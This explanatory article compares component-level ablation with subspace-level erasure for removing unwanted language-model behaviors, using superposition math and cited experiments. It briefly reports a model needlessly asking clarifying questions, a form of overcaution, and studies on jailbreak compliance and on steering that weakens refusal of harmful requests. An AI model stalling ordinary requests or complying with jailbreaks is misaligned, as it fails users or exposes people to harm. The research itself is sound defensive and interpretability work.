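# Removing unwanted behaviors from language models: subspace-level versus component-level interventions

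## What can be removed from a language model, and what counts as success?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text (a word or part of one) from the tokens before it. It learns many behaviors in training, and some are unwanted: it may produce insults, repeat a false fact, or answer a plain request with a needless question. Developers usually respond by training the model further. Another approach is to find what produces the behavior inside the trained model and disable it. Researchers do this at two levels. Component-level interventions disable parts that the architecture itself defines, such as an attention head or a neuron. Subspace-level interventions erase a direction, or a space of a few dimensions, from the internal vectors that many of those parts share. Either kind can remove too little and leave the behavior partly in place, or remove too much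 and damage other abilities.

### The parts of a transformer

Most language models are transformers, which means that they consist of a stack of similar layers. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that can run to several thousand entries. Every layer then adds to that vector twice. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the two steps roughly like this:

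x_mid = x + Attention(x and the vectors at earlier positions)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

After the last layer, one more matrix converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

The running vector is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself and that all layers use to exchange information. At any point it equals the original token vector plus everything earlier layers have added, so information stays in the stream until a later layer adds its negative.

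Attention heads and neurons both add vectors to the residual stream. An attention block contains several heads that work in parallel. Each head weighs the earlier positions in the text, takes a transformed sum of their vectors and adds the result at the current position, which moves information from one token to another. Each head works in a small space, often of 64 or 128 dimensions. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block consists of neurons and works on one position at a time. Each neuron computes a number, called its activation, from the stream, multiplies its own fixed vector by that number and adds the result to the stream.

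Researchers can also remove a single connection between components, called an edge, which is a finer intervention than removing a whole head or neuron. Because a head's input is a sum of earlier outputs, they can remove one term from the input to one head and leave it in place for all the others. In *Circuit Breaking*, Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023) represented GPT-2 Small, an early, small model, as a graph with 158 nodes (the input, the output, the heads and the MLP blocks) and 11,611 edges.

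Removing a direction can make sense because heads and neurons read their input along directions. Each multiplies the stream by a matrix or a vector, which amounts to measuring how far the stream extends along certain directions. The stream's individual coordinates have no special meaning. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space, along with every matrix that touches it, without changing the model's behavior. Neurons are a partial exception, because the nonlinear function in an MLP block acts on each neuron separately and so encourages single neurons to represent single features. Even so, most neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to apparently unrelated inputs. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has dimensions.

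The best-known example of a meaningful direction comes from older word vectors. Subtracting the vector for "Spain" from the vector for "Madrid" and adding the difference to "France" gives a vector close to "Paris", so the difference behaves like a direction for "capital of". The idea that models represent features as directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) separates a strong form, in which all features are directions, from a weak form, in which some are. The strong form has known exceptions, such as the days of the week, which models represent in a circle. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls a similarly strong claim "almost certainly false" for transformer language models, but accepts that directions approximate many features well. Evidence that one feature has a direction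 doesn't show that another does, so researchers need to test each behavior separately.

### Removing a part and removing a direction

Suppose a developer wants to stop Llama-3.3-70B from asking clarifying questions when a request conflicts mildly with its learned values. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) gave the model a hundred requests of this kind, such as drafting a message with an unkind premise. On 42 of them, the model asked a clarifying question instead of answering. This habit can serve as an example for both subspace-level and component-level interventions.

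At the component level, the developer looks for heads or neurons that contribute to the habit and replaces their output with something uninformative. This is ablation, and there are several candidates for the replacement:

- zero;
- the part's average output over many inputs (mean ablation);
- its output on another input drawn at random (resample ablation);
- its output on a matched input that differs only in the relevant respect (counterfactual ablation).

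Some researchers add random noise instead, which leaves part of the original information in place.

The choice of replacement value matters because a replacement can hurt the model in two ways, which Li and Janson distinguish in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. Deletion is the loss of the information that the part carried. Spoofing is the introduction of false information, so that the model treats the input as a different one or meets a combination of signals that never occurred in training. Only the harm from deletion shows what the part was for. To limit spoofing, Li and Janson searched for the constant that does the least harm and tested it on GPT-2 Small with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right continuation is "John". For the median head or MLP block, the damage under the best constant was 11.1% of the damage under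 zero ablation, 17.7% of that under resampling and 33.0% of that under mean ablation. This is one narrow task on one small model, but it suggests that a good part of the harm after a component's removal can come from the value put in its place.

At the subspace level the developer leaves every part running and edits the vector they share. Let U be a matrix whose columns are an orthonormal basis of the unwanted subspace, meaning that each column has length one and is perpendicular to the others. Then

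x′ = x − UUᵀx.

Uᵀx gives the coordinates of x inside the subspace, U turns those coordinates back into a vector, and subtracting that vector from x leaves the part of x that lies outside the subspace. When U has a single column u, the formula becomes x′ = x − u(uᵀx), and the operation is called directional ablation. For the clarifying questions, Jalal-Kamali found u by a common method, which averages the activations just before the model asks a question, subtracts the average just before it does anything else, and scales the difference to length one.

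A three-dimensional stream is enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the habit's direction is u = (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the token vector and two heads build up the stream as follows.

| | Vector | Amount along u |
|---|---|---|
| Token vector | (1, 1, 4) | 1.4 |
| Head A | (2, 1, 1) | 2.0 |
| Head B | (1, 0, 2) | 0.6 |
| Stream x (the sum) | (4, 2, 7) | 4.0 |
| Stream with head A set to zero | (2, 1, 6) | 2.0 |
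| Stream with u erased | (1.6, −1.2, 7) | 0 |

For the last row, uᵀx = 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 4, so the formula subtracts 4u = (2.4, 3.2, 0). Zeroing head A, the largest contributor, only halves the amount along u, because the token vector and head B supply the rest. It also subtracts 1 from the third coordinate, which is unrelated to the habit. Erasing u removes the whole amount and leaves the third coordinate unchanged.

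These numbers overstate the subspace method's advantage. If the model also uses u for another purpose, the erasure removes that too, whereas a real head might serve the unwanted habit and little else. One must also still choose a replacement value. The formula sets the coordinates inside the subspace to zero, but one can instead set them to their average, or to the values they take on another input x̃ by adding UUᵀx̃ to the result. Ferrando and colleagues call this last operation subspace patching; it is an interchange intervention confined to a subspace.

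The two levels differ in reach as well as in size. Zeroing a head removes one contribution at one layer, though later layers then compute from an altered stream. Directional ablation usually applies at many places. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) defines a form that applies at every token position and every layer, both before and after the attention block's addition, so that the stream never contains the direction. Jalal-Kamali likewise projected out one direction at all 80 layers of Llama, because later layers can write the direction back in if it is erased at only one layer. The direction is a single dimension out of 8,192, but erasing it everywhere alters whatever any head or MLP block writes along it.

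In that experiment, the clarifying questions fell from 21 to 9 on one set of 50 requests and from 23 to 5 on the other 50. As a control, Jalal-Kamali erased a random direction instead, and the counts barely changed (19 and 23). But the random erasure still changed the wording of 42 of the 50 answers in the first set and 44 in the second. An intervention can leave the target behavior intact and still alter most of the model's answers, so its measured effect depends heavily on what one counts as a change.

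### Efficacy and specificity

Li, Davies and Nadeau offer a formal definition of success. It rests on loss, the standard measure of how badly a model predicts a text: a model that readily continues toxic comments has low loss on toxic comments. Write L(M, D) for the loss of model M on texts drawn from a distribution D. A behavior is then any distribution D on which the loss is below some chosen threshold K. To remove the behavior is to produce a new model M* such that

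L(M*, D) > K, and

L(M*, D′) ≤ L(M, D′) for every behavior D′ disjoint from D.

A successful edit meets two conditions. The first is efficacy, which means the edited model has become bad at the target distribution. The second is specificity, which means the model has become no worse at any disjoint distribution, one that has no texts in common with the target. Collateral damage is a failure of specificity, an unintended loss or change in other behaviors.

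The definition is stricter than anyone can verify, because it covers every disjoint behavior and a tester can only try some. It also doesn't cover behaviors that overlap with the target, which are often the ones a developer cares about. For example, some requests are ambiguous and deserve a clarifying question. Whether losing those questions counts as success or damage depends on where the developer draws the boundary of D, which no formula can determine. In their trial on toxic text, Li, Davies and Nadeau measured specificity both on ordinary web text and on web text that followed a toxic passage, because they thought an edit would most likely destroy coherence after toxic input by accident. Testing abilities close to the target in this way seems right.

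Efficacy and specificity also trade off against each other. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) scored 23 ways of controlling a model's behavior on 15 metrics, using two sizes of the open model Gemma 2. Many of the methods were forms of steering, which changes activations while the model runs, often by adding a direction to them. Increasing a method's strength generally increased both the intended effect and the side effects. A method that does less damage at one setting may therefore just be weaker, so a fair comparison has to hold efficacy fixed or measure both effects across the full range of strengths.

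A common check for specificity is a general benchmark such as MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam across many subjects. Because the benchmark reports an average, completely losing an ability that matters for one question in 200 lowers the score by at most half a percentage point, and losing an ability that no question requires may not change it at all. Such a benchmark could easily miss damage to a model's refusal of dangerous requests. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) tested refusal directly with a set of harmful and harmless requests, and found that steering a model toward traits with no explicit tie to refusal could make it answer more of the harmful ones.

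The clearest case of damage that a general benchmark does not detect comes from knowledge editing, the practice of changing a model's weights so that it gives a different answer about a specific fact. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, made 1,000 such edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a cautious form of fine-tuning. The model's MMLU score stayed at 0.6275. Anand then asked it about facts that no edit had touched and supplied retrieved documents, some correct and some misleading. Accuracy fell from 0.592 before the edits to 0.471 after them. The model's confidence also became a poorer guide to whether it was right about which document to believe, and this decline was about twenty times larger than the decline caused by random weight changes of matched size.

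The edits did change a second general measure, perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. It went from 9.80 to 28.96. But when Anand added enough random noise to raise perplexity to 25.97, MMLU fell sharply to 0.3725, and the harm to this judgment was still somewhat smaller than after the edits. A developer could not have identified what the model had lost from either measure.

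There may be many such losses to look for. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) note that researchers usually check for side effects on a few hand-picked metrics. They instead scored 67 behaviors in each of three models while steering one behavior at a time. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs they tested showed a significant link, or roughly 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behavior. The typical side effect was modest, at 0.20 to 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with about 0.007 for a random direction. They added directions rather than erasing them, so the counts may not hold for ablation, but their results still caution against using the similarity between two behaviors' directions to predict side effects. That similarity explained at most 23% of the variation in how strongly one behavior affected the other, and a direction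 nearly perpendicular to the one for refusal could still change how often the model refused.

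## Why might removing a head or neuron remove more than intended?

Neurons and attention heads are units of the architecture, and training does not restrict each one to a single purpose. Because most neurons are polysemantic, zeroing one to remove a single feature (a property of the input, such as "this text is in French") also removes part of its other features. Erasing a direction causes a milder form of the same problem, because the directions for different features overlap. The size of the loss depends on the angles between features and can be calculated exactly for a small example.

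### Superposition

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks to compress a list of feature values and then recover it. The network receives n features x, squeezes them into a smaller number of dimensions m, and tries to rebuild the list:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of W is the direction that stores feature i. The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero, and b is a learned constant for each output. The network reads feature i by measuring how far h extends along that feature's direction. Any other active feature changes this reading unless its direction is perpendicular to feature i's. This effect is called interference.

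A network tolerates more interference when its features are rarely active. When five features were always active, a network with two dimensions stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. Rare features seldom occur together, so their interference seldom matters, and the ReLU removes it when it is negative. Networks without the ReLU never stored more features than they had dimensions. Large spaces have room for far more features than these toy examples, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the dimension.

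In this kind of superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons, so some features must share a neuron. Elhage and colleagues studied this in a network with ten features and five hidden neurons. When features were active at least half the time, each neuron represented one feature. When features were rarer, the three most important ones each kept their own neuron, while the next three shared two neurons. When features were very rare, all five neurons were polysemantic, meaning each represented more than one feature. The researchers warn that it is unclear how much of this applies to real language models.

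### Three features in two neurons

For three equally important, rare features in two dimensions, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle, with the directions 120 degrees apart. In a space of two neurons, they could be

f1 = (1, 0)

f2 = (−1/2, √3/2)

f3 = (−1/2, −√3/2)

Each vector has length one, and the dot product of any two is −1/2. If only f1 is active, the three readings are 1, −1/2 and −1/2, which the ReLU turns into 1, 0 and 0. The network can therefore recover any feature without error when it is active alone. Suppose f2 is the unwanted feature.

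Zeroing neuron 1 sets every first coordinate to zero. This destroys the harmless feature, f1, because it lies entirely on that neuron. The harmful feature, f2, becomes (0, √3/2) and keeps 75% of its squared length.

Zeroing neuron 2 works better. It leaves f1 intact and reduces f2 to 25% of its squared length, but it also does this to f3. Both features become the vector (−1/2, 0), so the network can no longer distinguish them. Before the ablation, f3 gave a reading of −1/2 along f2, which the ReLU set to zero. Now it gives +1/4, the same as f2, so f3 also triggers what is left of the unwanted feature.

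Directional ablation along f2 removes f2 completely. The projection of f1 onto f2 has coefficient −1/2, so

f1′ = f1 + ½ f2 = (3/4, √3/4),

with squared length 9/16 + 3/16 = 3/4. The same arithmetic turns f3 into (−3/4, −√3/4), also with squared length 3/4. Each harmless feature loses 25%.

| Intervention | f1 left | f2 left (unwanted) | f3 left | Share of the total loss that falls on f2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
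| Zero neuron 1 | 0% | 75% | 75% | 17% |
| Zero neuron 2 | 100% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Project out f2 | 75% | 0% | 75% | 67% |

All three interventions remove the same total, 1.5 units of squared length, and would do so along any other line in the plane. They differ only in where the loss falls. For features of length one, the 67% in the last row equals a quantity that Elhage and colleagues call a feature's dimensionality, the fraction of a dimension that it has to itself:

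D_i = 1 / Σ_j (f_i · f_j)²

When features are arranged in a triangle, each has 2/3 of a dimension. In a pentagon each has 2/5, and most of the loss from erasing one feature falls on the other four. In a pair of opposite directions each has 1/2, and erasing one feature also erases the other completely.

Directional ablation does less unintended damage here than zeroing a neuron, but the 25% figure makes it look slightly better than it is. After the erasure, f1′ and f3′ point in exactly opposite directions, so they cancel when both features are active at equal strength. This loss stays small only if the two features are rarely active together.

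### The general rule

Let f be a feature of length one, u the erased direction and θ the angle between them. Then f′ = f − u cos θ, and

‖f′‖² = 1 − 2cos²θ + cos²θ = 1 − cos²θ.

The feature loses cos²θ of its squared length, and a later component that reads along f receives 1 − cos²θ instead of 1. The loss is 3% at 80 degrees, 25% at 60 or 120 degrees, and 75% at 30 degrees.

Erasing one direction from a d-dimensional space removes, on average, 1/d of a random feature's squared length. This is because the squared coordinates of a unit vector along d perpendicular axes sum to one, and for a random vector they are equal on average. In the 8,192-dimensional residual stream of Llama-3.3-70B, the average loss is about 0.012%. Erasing a k-dimensional subspace removes k/d on average.

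Zeroing a neuron is the same as erasing a direction u that lies along that neuron's axis, so it also removes only 1/d of a random feature on average. But it may remove almost as little of the unwanted feature. If the unwanted feature is spread evenly over 100 neurons in a layer of 10,000, a developer has to zero all 100 to remove it, which also removes 1% of an unrelated feature on average. Erasing the unwanted feature's own direction would remove only 0.01% of the unrelated feature. The expected damage to unrelated features is therefore smaller with the subspace method, by a factor of roughly the number of neurons that share the unwanted feature. This advantage disappears when a single neuron holds the unwanted feature.

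Measurements of real models give some support to the 1/d average. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) examined four families of open models with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They found that the mean squared overlap between the vectors in the final matrix, which holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary, falls roughly as 1/d. This is indirect evidence about behaviors, because token vectors may not behave like directions for refusal or flattery.

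There is also a floor. If ν unit vectors share d dimensions and ν is larger than d, the largest overlap between any two is at least

√((ν − d) / (d(ν − 1))).

For three vectors in two dimensions this gives 1/2, the value in the triangle, so no other arrangement could have made the largest overlap between any pair smaller. Some collateral loss is unavoidable once a model uses superposition. The loss is also unlikely to be spread evenly across features, since less frequent features overlapped more in the toy networks that Liu and colleagues trained. If the same is true of language models, rare abilities are most at risk, and a general benchmark hardly tests those.

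### Related features are not random

The 1/d average is a poor guide to the damage done to abilities closely related to the unwanted one, which are usually the ones a developer worries about most. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, features that tended to appear together were placed at right angles if there was room and side by side if there wasn't, while features that never appeared together tended to point in opposite directions. Directional ablation damages a feature pointing nearly opposite to the ablated direction as badly as one pointing nearly the same way, because cos²θ is the same for an angle of 170 degrees as for one of 10.

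Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, argue that mutually exclusive features are common in language. If the subject of a sentence is Alice, for instance, it can't be Bob. They trained a 12-dimensional toy network on two groups of 20 features, with at most one feature per group active at a time. In the trained network, each group occupied its own five-dimensional subspace, perpendicular to the other's, so only features in the same group overlapped. Erasing one feature's direction would therefore leave the other group unchanged, while other features in the same group would lose about 1/5 of their squared length on average if they are evenly spread. For random directions in all 12 dimensions, the average loss would have been 1/12.

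Real text has richer correlations than this. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained networks to compress records of which of 10,000 common words appear in passages of Wikipedia. Under tight compression, or with a training penalty on large weights, words with related meanings formed clusters. Some of the interference between words was useful, whereas in the earlier toy models it was noise to filter out. For example, "December" and "Christmas" often occur together, so the presence of one rightly raises the network's estimate for the other.

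The cos²θ rule underestimates the loss when interference is useful. Suppose the cosine between the directions for "December" and "Christmas" is 0.3. Erasing the "December" direction removes only 9% of the signal that "Christmas" produces itself. But it also removes the boost that "Christmas" gets whenever "December" is present, which is 0.3 times the strength of "December". This second loss grows with cos θ instead of its square, so it is much larger at moderate overlaps. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) similarly attributes some interference to the relationships between concepts and not to a shortage of space.

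To bound the damage without knowing which features exist, *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) considers the worst case over every direction whose overlap with the steered one is at most some small ε. If an edit moves the activation by β along the steered direction only, the reading of any such feature changes by at most εβ. This is reassuring only if ε is small for the features that matter, an assumption most likely to fail for related features.

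Losing more signal also doesn't necessarily change behavior more. A 25% drop in a later component's input may not affect its output, while a 3% drop may be enough to change it if the component is close to a threshold. This may be part of why Ong and colleagues found that the similarity between two behaviors' directions explained so little of the side effects of steering.

### Attention heads with several jobs

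A neuron that serves two features writes both along the same vector, so later layers need other neurons to determine which feature is present. An attention head can write in many dimensions. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) point out in *HeadVis* that a head can put unrelated results in different directions, which later layers can read separately. A head can therefore be polysemantic without superposition. Zeroing such a head removes all of its functions, whereas erasing the right direction could remove one and spare the rest.

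*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* describes transformers trained on artificial sequences in which several independent factors evolve at once. The transformers represented each factor in its own subspace, perpendicular to the others, but the attention heads did not necessarily follow the same division. Depending on the data, the number of heads, and the course of training, a head could specialize in one factor, share one with other heads, or contribute to several.

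*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024) is the broadest survey of heads in a real language model. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few active features from a large dictionary. Kissane and colleagues trained one for each layer of GPT-2 Small, using the layer's combined head outputs. Each feature's direction divides into one slice per head, and the relative length of a slice indicates how much that head contributes to the feature. For each of the model's 144 heads, they inspected the texts that activated the ten features with the largest slices. All ten features were closely related in only 14 heads, which suggests that about 90% of the heads do at least two different things.

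That percentage depends on human judgment about ten features per head, and Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed some single-purpose heads. They checked one head, 10.2 (layer 10, index 2), without using the SAE. It had seemed to copy digits from earlier in a text and to complete the random-looking endings of web addresses. They built a test set for each task and ablated the heads of layer 10 one at a time. On both tasks, removing head 10.2 raised the loss more than removing any other head in the layer. Ablating it to stop the model from completing links would also have damaged the model's ability to number a series of images.

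Heads with several functions appear in both smaller and larger models. In a four-layer transformer without MLP blocks, one head continues repeated sequences, attends to preceding tokens, and matches lines of code by their indentation, depending on the context. Disabling it at the relevant position worsens the model's predictions in all three cases. In Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5, Luger and colleagues re-examined an early head that previous work had linked to measuring the width of a line of text. They found that it also joins the tokens of years, such as "1" and "776" in 1776, and the pieces of long words such as "interpretability". The head's internal activations formed a separate cluster for each of the three behaviors.

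Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, looked for several computations inside a single head or MLP block. For every head and MLP block in GPT-2 Small, they used singular value decomposition to write the matrices as sums of simple maps, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. They then learned which maps the model needs for a given task. About 9% of the maps were enough to complete sentences like the one about Mary and John that Li and Janson used with an accuracy of 0.70, compared with 0.79 for the whole model.

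Head 9.6, which matters for this task, contained several distinct operations. One direction separated names from actions, with average values of +3.5 for words like "Kevin" and −4.4 for words like "gave". Another marked how prominent a name was. A third responded to the first token of any text 20 to 25 times more strongly than to later ones, and heads in other layers contained a similar direction. The first two could well be steps in one larger operation, so this head is weaker evidence of unrelated functions than head 10.2. Ahmad and colleagues also acknowledge having no formal reason to expect each singular direction to match a real subroutine. Still, a developer who removed head 9.6 to change how the model picks names would also remove the direction that responds to the first token.

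Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, note that two heads may do the same job, so removing either has little effect but removing both has a large one. If a developer therefore removes a group of heads to get rid of one behavior, the model also loses whatever else those heads do.

### Specialized heads and features that are not lines

Removing a component does not always cause wide damage, because some components have a narrow role. *Do Multilingual LLMs have specialized language heads?* (2026) reports that when heads in a multilingual model were masked, some mattered only for English, some only for Hindi, and others for both. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) reports a similar mixture in models used for translation, with many heads tied to a specific relation between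 words and a few "general-purpose" heads that helped with several.

Even heads that look like duplicates can have different roles. GPT-2 Small has two heads in layer 5 that continue repeated sequences, so after "A B C … A B" they attend to C. Kissane and colleagues altered real texts so that only the last token before C still matched. Head 5.1 almost stopped attending to C (its average score fell from 0.55 to 0.05), while head 5.5 kept a score of 0.43. Head 5.1 would therefore be a fairly precise target for removing a behavior that depends on long repetitions.

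Even a head with a single role may do more than its label suggests. Earlier work on Claude Haiku 3.5 had identified a head that selects the answer to multiple-choice questions. When Luger and colleagues examined the texts on which the head was most active, none was a multiple-choice question. The head seemed to find whatever content the model was about to repeat, including the label in a sentiment task or the next speaker in a dialogue. Their best guess is that the head has a single role, but ablating it to stop multiple-choice answers would probably affect these other behaviors too.

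Directional ablation also works poorly on features that are not single directions. In the word networks of Prieto and colleagues, the months of the year formed a circle, much as the days of the week do in language models, because neighboring months tend to appear in the same passages. If the twelve months were evenly spaced on an idealized circle, erasing the direction for December would also completely remove June, which is directly opposite. By the cos²θ rule, January and November would lose 75%, while March and September would lose nothing. Erasing the whole plane removes the months as a group, but erasing one direction cannot remove a single month and leave the other eleven intact.

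Some behaviors may need far more than two dimensions. Luger and colleagues suspect that certain attention computations need nearly as many dimensions as a whole head has, and the answer-selection head's computation may be one of them. Erasing a subspace that large from the residual stream would also delete whatever the other heads write there, so removing the head might well do less damage.

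## What happens when whole components are removed?

Removing a few components often weakens an unwanted behavior with little harm to a model's general performance, but it seldom eliminates the behavior, partly because other components compensate for the ones removed. In experiments so far, the remaining behavior has been at least as large a problem as damage to other abilities, which one would expect to be widespread when heads and neurons are polysemantic.

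### Cutting edges to reduce toxic text

In 2023, Li and colleagues applied their definition of behavior removal to toxic text in GPT-2 Small. They cut edges, the connections between components, instead of whole heads because one head can have several functions (polysemanticity). A head sends its output to many later components, and the unwanted behavior may depend on only a few of those edges. Cutting just those edges leaves the others in place, but this helps only when the head's functions use different edges, since cutting an edge blocks everything sent along it.

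To choose the edges, they gave each of the 11,611 edges a weight w between 0 and 1. If an edge runs from component A to component B, then B receives

w · v + (1 − w) · μ,

where v is A's actual output and μ is the replacement value, either zero or A's average output. All weights start at 1, which reproduces the original model. Training then adjusts these weights, while the model's own parameters stay fixed, to minimize

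L(ordinary text) − α · L(toxic text) + λ · (penalty for cutting edges).

The first term preserves the model's predictions on ordinary web text, the second rewards bad predictions on toxic text, and the third discourages unnecessary cuts. Because λ grows during training, the search first finds a set of cuts that works and then drops the ones that aren't needed. At the end, each weight becomes either 0 or 1. The toxic examples were posts from 4chan's Politically Incorrect board that an automated classifier had scored above 0.9 out of 1 for toxicity.

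The search cut 12 edges when the replacement value was zero and 84 when it was the average. Li and colleagues compared both edits with three methods that change the model's parameters. Gradient ascent trains the model only to predict toxic text badly. Task arithmetic trains a copy of the model on toxic text and subtracts the resulting change in parameters from the original. Joint fine-tuning uses the first two terms of the formula above but lets every parameter change.

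| Model | Toxicity of its completions | Loss on toxic text | Loss on ordinary text | Loss on ordinary text after a toxic passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.453 | 4.954 | 4.264 | 4.617 |
| 12 edges cut (zero) | 0.328 | 5.027 | 4.280 | 4.623 |
| 84 edges cut (average) | 0.280 | 4.895 | 4.180 | 4.515 |
| Task arithmetic | 0.351 | 5.357 | 4.427 | 4.731 |
| Joint fine-tuning | 0.009 | 11.817 | 4.240 | 7.402 |
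| Gradient ascent | 0.015 | 21.339 | 15.287 | 18.415 |

Cutting 12 edges reduced average toxicity by a little over a quarter and raised perplexity on ordinary text by less than 2%. Task arithmetic is the fairest comparison because it reduced toxicity by a similar amount, but it did more damage on both measures of ordinary text. Joint fine-tuning almost eliminated the toxicity, but it also raised the model's perplexity on ordinary text following a toxic passage about sixteenfold. Li and colleagues expected an edit to destroy this kind of nearby ability. Neither set of cuts reduced toxicity nearly as much as joint fine-tuning did, so we can't tell from the table which method would do less damage for the same reduction in toxicity.

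The cuts look even weaker by the formal definition, which requires the loss on toxic text to rise above the threshold K. With 12 edges cut, the loss rose only from 4.954 to 5.027. With 84 edges cut, it fell, so the edited model predicted other people's toxic comments slightly better than before, even though it wrote less toxic text itself. That may suit many purposes, such as comment moderation, where a model should recognize abuse without producing it. However, "removing toxicity" can mean either making a model write less toxic text or making it worse at predicting such text, and a test of one doesn't measure the other.

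Li and colleagues also argue that a mask is safer than fine-tuning because it has so few settings. Ordinary web text contains some toxic passages, and the first term of the objective rewards the model for predicting them. A model with millions of free parameters could satisfy both terms by memorizing its toxic training examples and remaining toxic elsewhere. A mask of 11,611 switches has much less capacity to memorize. Memorization is a reasonable concern when examples of the bad behavior are scarce, but the experiment doesn't show it happening. The researchers stopped fine-tuning early to prevent it, and the fine-tuned model's completions were almost never toxic.

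Edge ablation removed its target much more fully in a smaller network. Li and colleagues trained a network with 50 hidden neurons to classify handwritten digits, then used 30 images of one digit, such as a 3, to choose which of its 38,000 connections to cut. They had merged the digits into five pairs so that the method couldn't just disconnect the output for "3". With five pairs, guessing would be right 20% of the time. Cutting 400 connections reduced accuracy on new images of 3s from nearly perfect to 21%, and accuracy on other digits from 99% to 97%. Each connection in this network is a single weight, whereas an edge in the GPT-2 graph carries the whole output of a head or MLP block to another component, which may be too coarse a unit to isolate a behavior.

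### Removing heads and neurons

More recently, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) applied head ablation to jailbreaks, which are prompts that wrap a harmful request in text designed to make a model comply. In an appendix to *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, they looked for heads that cause this compliance. They ranked heads by simple measures, such as how much the size of a head's output changed, then narrowed the list by ablating candidates on a training set. Setting the selected heads to zero substantially reduced compliance on new jailbreak prompts. Responses to harmless instructions stayed near their usual level, so the models were not simply refusing everything, though Gautam and colleagues still call this "a coarse edit".

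Gautam and colleagues also tried milder versions, such as multiplying the output of the same heads by 0.5, but the effects were weak and inconsistent. With steering, a developer can usually accept less of the intended effect in exchange for fewer side effects, but these heads offered no such tradeoff. It is also unclear what the heads do. The researchers had suspected that jailbreaks work by drawing attention away from the harmful request and toward the text wrapped around it, but attention shifted this way about equally whether or not the model complied.

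In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) searched three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters for small groups of heads that matter for one ability and little else. The search covered six families of tasks: arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates, clock times and, as a control, factual recall. For each family in each model, Quirke looked for up to five heads whose removal hurt that family more than any other. The search found a cleanly selective group in 13 of the 18 cases. In two more cases the damage was wider, and in three the search failed.

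Removing a selective group of heads can still do some damage to other tasks. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, removing five heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer to clock-time problems, the target task, by 1.875 nats, making it about 6.5 times less likely. In the worst-affected other family of problems, the drop was 0.486 nats, making the right answer about 1.6 times less likely.

Quirke then tested whether the most important of those five heads stores the operation in the prompt. If it does, copying its activation from an addition problem into a subtraction problem should push the model toward adding. This raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209 nats, but a control activation from another subtraction problem raised it by 1.338 nats. The head seems to carry broad information about the prompt, so a developer who labeled it "time addition" would underestimate how much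 other information is lost when it is removed.

Neurons are smaller than heads, so removing them might be more precise. In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) studied words with two unrelated meanings, such as "bank". They scored each neuron by the difference between its average activations for the two meanings, divided by the standard deviation. Neurons that scored above 2 counted as sense-selective, and active neurons that scored below 0.5 counted as sense-blind, meaning they respond to the word whichever meaning it has. They then replaced the activations of groups of 142 neurons in GPT-2 with their averages and measured how much the model's perplexity changed on sentences with each meaning, across 53 words.

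| Neurons removed | Change for meaning A | Change for meaning B | Specificity (size of the difference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective for A | +0.55 | −0.10 | 0.66 |
| Selective for B | +0.10 | +2.62 | 2.52 |
| Random | −0.64 | −0.32 | 0.32 |
| Sense-blind | −0.07 | +0.17 | 0.24 |

Ait Hou and Hwa report that removing sense-selective neurons was 6.6 times more specific than removing sense-blind ones. That figure matches the average specificity of the two selective groups divided by that of the sense-blind group. Most of it comes from meaning B, and the ratio for meaning A alone is less than 3. Removing random neurons also scored as more specific than removing sense-blind ones, because the measure counts any difference between the two columns, even when the model improved on both meanings. Removing the neurons for meaning A was only about twice as specific as removing random ones.

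The selective neurons nonetheless have a fairly precise effect in GPT-2, though this is less certain in larger models. In models of up to 345 million parameters, removing selective neurons changed the output 3 to 5 times as much as removing the other groups did. At 12 to 13 billion parameters, the ratio fell to between 1.2 and 2.1. All of these changes were tiny in absolute terms, and fewer than 1% of neurons were selective. Choosing such neurons may therefore keep damage low largely because it removes very little.

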